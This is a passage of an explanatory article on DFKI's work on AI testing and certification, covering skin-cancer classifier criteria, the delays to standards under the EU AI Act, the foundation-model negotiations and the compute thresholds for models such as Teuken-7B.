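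*Trustworthy AI*, an article on DFKI's website, describes two kinds of tool that the programme plans. A quality platform recommends techniques to developers while they are building a system, and a test platform measures the result. In the article, Andreas Dengel, who heads DFKI's Kaiserslautern site, argues that scientists and companies should work out test criteria together, especially for critical uses such as diagnosis and autonomous vehicles.

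The finished standard has a narrower scope than the project page suggests. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), a press release from one of the partners, presents it as a voluntary standard for systems below the high-risk threshold, along with an online testing portal. The Act requires little or nothing of many of these systems, so a company might use the standard to impress customers. The standard does not create a presumption of conformity. The skin cancer software, one of DFKI's test cases, will usually fall outside the standard because medical device law normally requires a notified body to assess diagnostic software of this kind, which makes the AI high-risk.

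CERTAIN, a European centre for research on trusted AI, does more basic work. Its founding director, Philipp Slusallek, says its purpose is to develop certification, connect researchers across Europe and write ethical guidelines. Its researchers look for ways to guarantee how a system will behave, both through its design and by testing it under many conditions.

In a related DFKI project, VeryHuman, researchers try to prove that a humanoid robot's movements stay safe and stable. The robot can't practise millions of steps without breaking, so they build a mathematical model of how it walks. A proof could give a strong guarantee, but only as far as the model matches the real robot. DFKI hopes the method could eventually lead to something like a TÜV seal for robots. Krüger rejected a general "AI TÜV" in 2020, but a seal for one type of machine would fit his view that checks should depend on how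 AI is used.

### Skin cancer detection, criterion by criterion

DFKI's skin-image prototype SkinDoc, in development since 2020, went on permanent display at MISSION KI's Berlin centre in January 2025, according to a press release on the German science news service idw. TrustifAI's criteria include transparency, fairness, data protection, robustness and cybersecurity. The mole app discussed earlier illustrated robustness. The other criteria raise different problems, and some of them conflict with each other.

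**Fairness** is the hardest to see in an overall score. Suppose a developer tests the app on 1,000 images of cancers, 950 from patients with light skin and 50 from patients with dark skin. If the app finds 874 of the first group and 30 of the second, it has found 90.4 percent of all the cancers but missed 40 percent of those in patients with dark skin. With only 50 cases, the true detection rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 72 percent. A fairness test therefore needs separate results for each group and enough cases in each.

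heise online's *DFKI project*, a report from the Hannover Messe, says that AI diagnosis of skin diseases is not yet reliable for all population groups. DFKI researchers there presented MedGenAI, a project that generates artificial images of skin diseases to reduce bias in diagnostic systems. These images may help with training, but using them as test cases is riskier, because the generator may get wrong the conditions that were rare in its training data.

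**Data protection** affects the fairness test because health data and ethnic origin are sensitive data under EU law. The Digital Omnibus lets providers use such data to find and correct bias under strict conditions, including that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. If MedGenAI's images were good enough for bias checks, developers might lose this legal ground for using real patients' data.

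Transparency should help a doctor notice the app's mistakes. The app might highlight the part of the image that led to its result, and a doctor who sees a ruler or a hair highlighted would know to ignore the result. A tester would have to check that the highlighted area really influenced the result, because a convincing but wrong explanation could do more harm than no explanation.

**Cybersecurity** covers deliberate attacks. An attacker might alter an image slightly so that the app misjudges it, or add false examples to the training data. Passing the test with blurred pictures would not show that the app can withstand either attack.

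All these tests can provide evidence for a conformity assessment, but the notified body still has to reach its own judgement, even when a system does well in a DFKI laboratory.

### Expertise and interest

DFKI is well placed to develop such tests because its researchers build the systems and have seen them fail. They have also worked with people who see the systems differently, including the dermatologists and health ethics researchers from other institutions with whom they co-wrote *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*, a study of a skin lesion classifier.

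The institute also gains when companies need testing. Its Kaiserslautern centre offers them individual consulting with quality checks for specific AI applications, and the federal digital ministry paid for TrustifAI. This interest matters more when DFKI researchers argue that industry needs more certification, since DFKI would probably do some of the work. It matters less when they report that a test reveals a weakness in a classifier, because other laboratories can repeat the test. It would also be better for another laboratory to test SkinDoc than for DFKI to judge its own prototype by its own methods.

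### Late standards and new deadlines

DIN and DKE suggested in 2022 that existing international standards could be a good starting point for European ones. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, seemed to be a candidate when the international bodies ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. But the European Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard on quality management. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* also cautions that ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI and does not set technical requirements for a particular system. A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell a product that breaks the Act.

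Work on the standards has taken longer than planned. The Commission published a draft of its request in May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation circulated to member states, reported that JTC 21 was still developing the standards that year. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two organisations adopted in October 2025. If national members approve a draft during the consultation stage, it can now skip the final vote, and the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but companies may start following a standard while known objections to it are still unresolved.

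The delay supports the Roadmap's warning that consensus takes time and that the Act's transition periods had to be long enough for the standards to be ready. The Roadmap is less convincing on the alternative, the "common specifications" that the draft allowed the Commission to write itself if standards were missing. DIN and DKE wanted these only as a last resort, arguing that they would create a rival system that was less open and less inclusive. The final Act limits the power largely to cases where the standards bodies refuse a request, miss a deadline or deliver inadequate work. Common specifications might have filled the gap left by the late standards, but the recitals of the Digital Omnibus list them as delayed too.

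The openness of the standards system has also come into dispute. A letter from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describes how a complainant met the Commission in January 2025 and discussed transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21. A complaint does not prove that the committee is closed or one-sided, but the Roadmap had treated the committee's openness as a settled advantage.

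The first standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described it as a harmonised standard before the Commission had cited it. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. A provider that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but it still needs other evidence that its system is accurate, robust and secure. When EN 18286 came out, CEN and CENELEC described it as one of the first building blocks, with standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging to follow.

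Lawmakers had meanwhile postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus. Most had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The new dates were 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union cited late standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

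The Omnibus also addressed some of the problems the Roadmap had predicted. A notified body seeking approval under both the AI Act and a product law will be able to file a single application if the product law provides for one. For 18 months from July 2026, bodies already approved under product laws may, on certain conditions, assess AI in those products without separate approval under the Act. Machinery is no longer directly within the Act's scope, as Hacker, Kilian and Costas had proposed for regulated products in general, but medical devices still are.

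The maker of the mole app therefore has until August 2028 to comply. The new dates will apply even if the standard on robustness is late again.

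## Foundation models and general-purpose AI

The hardest argument in the final negotiations was about foundation models. They have no single purpose, so they were hard to classify by intended use. Lawmakers had to decide whether to impose duties on the companies that train these models, or to regulate the models only once they were built into products such as recruitment software or medical devices.

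### Who should answer for a model

The Bundestag held a hearing in May 2023, three weeks before the European Parliament voted on the draft AI Act. According to the transcript, Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said that a developer can neither foresee nor control what its customers do with a model. He compared parts of the draft to holding computer manufacturers responsible for nasty letters people write on their computers.

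Sandra Wachter, a technology lawyer at Oxford, compared foundation models to potter's clay. Whoever supplies the clay has to make sure it isn't poisonous, whether the potter makes a vase or an ashtray. She argued that bias gets into a model during training and passes into every product built on it.

Each comparison fits part of the problem, because Aleph Alpha can't know how a hospital will use its model and the hospital can't know what was in the training data. Hacker proposed dividing the duties along these lines, with a few minimum standards for all models and most other duties applying to specific applications.

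Parliament went further in June. CMS Law-Now's *AI Act* (2023) describes new duties along the whole supply chain, with specific ones for foundation model providers. Before releasing a model, these providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, check their data sources, test and document the model, and register it in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties also covered models under open-source licences.

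LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets for training AI, had already warned in an April open letter, *A CALL TO PROTECT OPEN-SOURCE AI IN EUROPE* (2023), that broad rules for foundation models could stifle open research. It considered such research essential for developing and studying large models safely.

### Self-regulation or law

Spain, which held the Council presidency that autumn, sought a three-tier compromise. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) explains that all foundation models would have had transparency duties and "very capable" ones would have had more. The third tier was for general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users.

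Negotiators failed to agree on this on 24 October. According to the law firm GOERG (2023), a revised Spanish draft of 5 November failed too, and on 9 November Germany, France and Italy rejected comprehensive rules for foundation models. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that the three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November asking instead for a code of conduct, which they called "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would have had to publish information about each model's abilities and limits, but at first would have faced no penalties for breaking the code.

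It is hard to see what would have made the code mandatory. Hacker raised this problem at a press briefing on 7 December, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023). He said a company that loses interest in self-regulation can just leave, and gave Elon Musk's Twitter as an example. Lawmakers could keep the basic duties in the Act and put the details in a code. This would address the governments' reasonable worry that a law is much harder to update than a code when the technology changes every few months.

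The German AI Association (2023) agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on applications, and it opposed classifying models by the computation used to train them. But many of its members build products on other companies' models, and the association wrote that without proper documentation, these firms would face legal risks they couldn't manage. It therefore supported a short, clearly defined list of minimum duties for model developers, which was more than the governments were offering.

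The likely cost was also disputed. Hacker cited a study by The Future Society, a non-profit, which estimated that for a top model costing around €60 million to develop, meeting Parliament's duties would cost about 1 percent of that amount. He thought Aleph Alpha and its French competitor Mistral could afford this. But the percentage would be higher for a small model because some compliance costs are fixed, as Hacker had told the Bundestag in May.

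The December deal had two binding tiers, with the stricter one for models that pose "systemic risk". Spain had suggested a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for the upper tier. Hacker preferred 10<sup>24</sup>, to make sure it covered GPT-4, and the negotiators settled on 10<sup>25</sup>. Three days after the briefing, Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, called the agreement extremely important but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open source.

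### What DFKI's leaders said at the time

Krüger signed the business letter against Parliament's text in June 2023. There is no known public statement by him or Slusallek on the three governments' November paper. Krüger's signature on the June letter doesn't show his view of that paper, since Hacker also signed the letter and says he opposed self-regulation from the start. The letter's call for broad legal principles, with the details left to an expert body, is closer to the final deal than to a code without penalties.

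In a statement on 26 June 2023, Slusallek's network CLAIRE argued that AI is "too important to leave to industry alone" and that Europe needs a massive public effort to keep the best research and technology widely available (CLAIRE, 2023). The summary, *AI made in Europe*, calls for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and warns that regulation without innovation will not end Europe's dependence on AI from elsewhere. The statement argues for public investment but gives little idea of which duties CLAIRE wanted model developers to have.

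It is unclear what Kersting, Dengel and Georg Rehm, a language technology researcher at DFKI, thought of the governments' plan. They may have commented in talks or by signing letters. In September 2023, LAION sent Parliament a second letter, *TOWARDS A TRANSPARENT AI FUTURE*, backed by many AI researchers.

In his written statement for the May hearing, DFKI's Kellermann argued that wider use in specialised companies would require a different kind of foundation model that was multilingual, carefully curated and efficient in its use of data and energy. He pointed to the OpenGPT-X project but didn't discuss what the law should require of it. Jan Peters, a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt who also leads a research department at DFKI, was due to speak at the December press briefing but fell ill.

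DFKI did not necessarily share the positions of the German government or of its own research partners. Aleph Alpha and the German AI Association, which both lobbied on foundation models, were in the OpenGPT-X consortium with DFKI, but this did not commit DFKI to their demands.

### Krüger on language models in 2024

DFKI published much more on the subject in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force. In an article in the DFKI magazine, Krüger wrote that tools such as GPT-4 often meet the requirements for trustworthy AI only to a small degree, which severely limits their use in medicine and law. He blamed secrecy, since developers often withhold a model's parameters, its training data and methods, and the settings it uses to generate answers.

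He also sympathised with companies that have to adopt AI without knowing exactly what the Act will mean for them, and argued that they need verifiable standards and reliable tests. In one heading he called for removing the barriers to innovation that regulation creates, but in the text below it he suggested that stricter safety requirements could in the long run make users more willing to accept AI and companies more confident about investing in it. He was more favourable to demanding rules here than in 2022, when he warned about overregulation.

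His editorial in the same issue is less precise about the law. Krüger says that current technology only partly meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and his main example is large language models, because they are opaque. But these requirements apply to a high-risk system that a company builds with a language model, while the model itself comes under the separate rules for general-purpose AI. A developer can meet all of those separate rules with a model that is unsuitable for diagnosing patients.

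The editorial also lists explainability as a requirement. Article 13 of the Act is less demanding than this suggests. It requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but it doesn't require anyone to trace each answer through the neural network, so an opaque model is not automatically barred from high-risk uses. Krüger's statement makes sense as an expert's judgement of the technology, but he cites no test results to support it.

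### What open models let outsiders check

Krüger presents open models as "one possible way" to safer and more trustworthy AI. In an interview in the same issue, André Meyer-Vitali, who works at DFKI's CERTAIN centre, says that large language models are opaque because they are huge, highly connected networks that capture statistical relationships. His colleague Simon Ostermann adds that many companies also keep the details of their models secret. Publishing a model solves the problem of secrecy but not the opacity that Meyer-Vitali describes.

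Still, a hospital that has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model on its own computers and test it on thousands of German discharge letters without sending patient data to anyone. It can keep the same version for years, whereas a company that offers a model online may change it overnight. Researchers can also use the weights to study how the model works internally. Ostermann mentions studies that traced sexist behaviour to particular components, which researchers could then switch off. His own group uses similar methods to find out whether language models learn complex rules or only reproduce facts.

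With the training data, outsiders can also check whether the model was trained on the hospital's test letters. If it was, it may have memorised them, and a high score would mean little. Outsiders can also look for private information and copyrighted books, or measure how much of the text is in Estonian.

Even with both, nobody can read off why a model gave a particular answer. LAION's September letter compares open-source AI to Linux, whose flaws a worldwide community can find and fix. But programmers can read Linux line by line, while a model's weights are billions of unlabelled numbers. Finding the component behind one known bias doesn't reveal what else the model has learned. Full access to the data would in principle let someone retrain the model to see what changes, but few outsiders could afford to.

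Openness also creates risks, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. For this reason, Hacker argued in December 2023 that open models should meet the same minimum standards as closed ones.

Occiglot, a research collective that DFKI helped to start, shows how hard it is to be fully open. In the magazine, Rehm and Patrick Schramowski say that good research needs open access to both models and training data. Occiglot has collected about 230 million cleaned documents in ten languages, including more than 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of German, and is making them public. But it has trouble getting enough time on Europe's supercomputers, so it builds on existing models from Meta and Mistral, whose training data, Rehm and Schramowski openly acknowledge, are undocumented. Outsiders can inspect what Occiglot added, but most of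 what its models can do comes from training on text that nobody outside Meta or Mistral can examine.

### Teuken-7B under the Act

The OpenGPT-X consortium trained Teuken-7B from scratch and released it in November 2024. The model has about 7 billion parameters and covers all 24 official EU languages. The consortium trained the first release on about 4 trillion tokens of text.

A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter per token. Two are for producing a prediction and four for working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For Teuken-7B this gives

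6 × (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 1.68 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

The systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> is about 60 times as high. A model of Teuken's size would need roughly 240 trillion tokens to reach it.

Teuken is much closer to the lower boundary. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission says that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Teuken passes this test, but if it had been trained on only about 2.4 trillion tokens, it would have been at the threshold. The threshold is only an indication, and a model above it doesn't count if it can do just one narrow task.

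The guidelines treat a group that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation, or more than a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations if the original figure is unknown. Occiglot's model for five European languages added 293 billion tokens of training to Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. This took about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which is below the second threshold.

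| Training run or threshold | Operations |
|---|---|
| Occiglot's additional training of the Mistral model | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Modifier becomes a provider, if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Model normally counts as general-purpose | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Teuken-7B | 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Act presumes systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> |

Occiglot would therefore probably have no duties as a model provider, while the providers of Teuken would have some. An open-source licence reduces those duties. Under Article 53, a provider of an open model without systemic risk doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or supply information to companies that build on the model. It still has to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

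To qualify, the provider has to release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The consortium released Teuken in two versions, one under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and one for research only. The Apache version should qualify, but the research version should not, because the guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use.

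The exemption only partly fits DFKI's argument for openness. Publishing the weights makes some paperwork unnecessary because outsiders can test the model themselves. But weights don't reveal what was in the training data, and a provider can claim the exemption without publishing that data. The required summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, so a hospital couldn't learn from it whether its test letters were in the training data.

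### Later views from DFKI

The German federal government nominated Krüger to represent the country on the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts helped to produce. The report reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI and does not recommend particular policies, so his involvement gives little indication of his view of the Act.

In DFKI's press release *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (29 January 2025), he says the greatest danger comes from AI that makes mistakes, because it could gradually influence society as it becomes part of everyday life. He also wants Germany and Europe to invest more in safety technology and promote innovation, rather than rely on regulation alone to contain risks.

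The Act's upper tier does little about the danger that worries him most. A small model trained with far fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations could do this kind of damage by giving slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people. Tests of the products people use and the rules for high-risk systems are more relevant to this danger. The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier because of its reach, but it decides this case by case.

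DFKI discussed the Act again after the Paris summit of February 2025, in a press release titled *AI Action Summit*. The release is closer to an institutional statement than a signed essay is, but it presents the views of Krüger, Dengel, Kersting and Slusallek together without attributing individual points to any of them. The four describe clear rules as a condition for public acceptance of AI and call for standard tests and certification, especially in medicine and autonomous systems. They also say that Europe's AI strategy must not remain "a mere regulatory project".

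Their technical argument is that generative models have fundamental limits, particularly in symbolic reasoning, and that Europe should therefore develop "neuro-explicit" AI, which combines such models with explicit knowledge and formal logic. DFKI does research on these systems, so in the press release it is also arguing for its own work.

The claim about limits has held up poorly, since large generative models were producing original mathematical proofs by late 2026. However, separate software often checked each step, an arrangement much like the combination the four experts recommended. Their claim that the Act explicitly demands explainability has the same weakness as Krüger's editorial.

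In an interview on 26 March 2025, *We are at the very forefront of research* (Lüber, 2025), Kersting said the Act was not making life difficult for Europe. He argued that it would be "negligent" not to regulate AI sensibly, and found it odd that the United States, a country full of warning signs, would exempt such a risky technology. But he said overregulation was "not the way forward either". He expected demand for well-regulated, reliable AI to grow. He didn't say which of the Act's rules he would keep or drop.

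He also doubted that ever bigger models were the best approach, and thought smaller ones could often do the same work if developers split a task into parts. Aleph Alpha was one of his examples of German success. He is an investor in the company and runs a laboratory that it funds at his university. These ties make his praise for the company less persuasive, but they make his support for regulation somewhat more so, because the company's chief executive had asked for as little regulation as possible.

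### The rules in late 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The delays in the Digital Omnibus apply to high-risk systems and do not change these dates.

A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how providers can meet their duties on transparency, copyright and, for the largest models, safety and security. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed it, while Meta refused. The code is voluntary and easier to revise than the Act, which gives Germany, France and Italy some of what they wanted in 2023. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must still comply with the Act.

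Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include the first release of Teuken-7B, whose providers will need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data by then.
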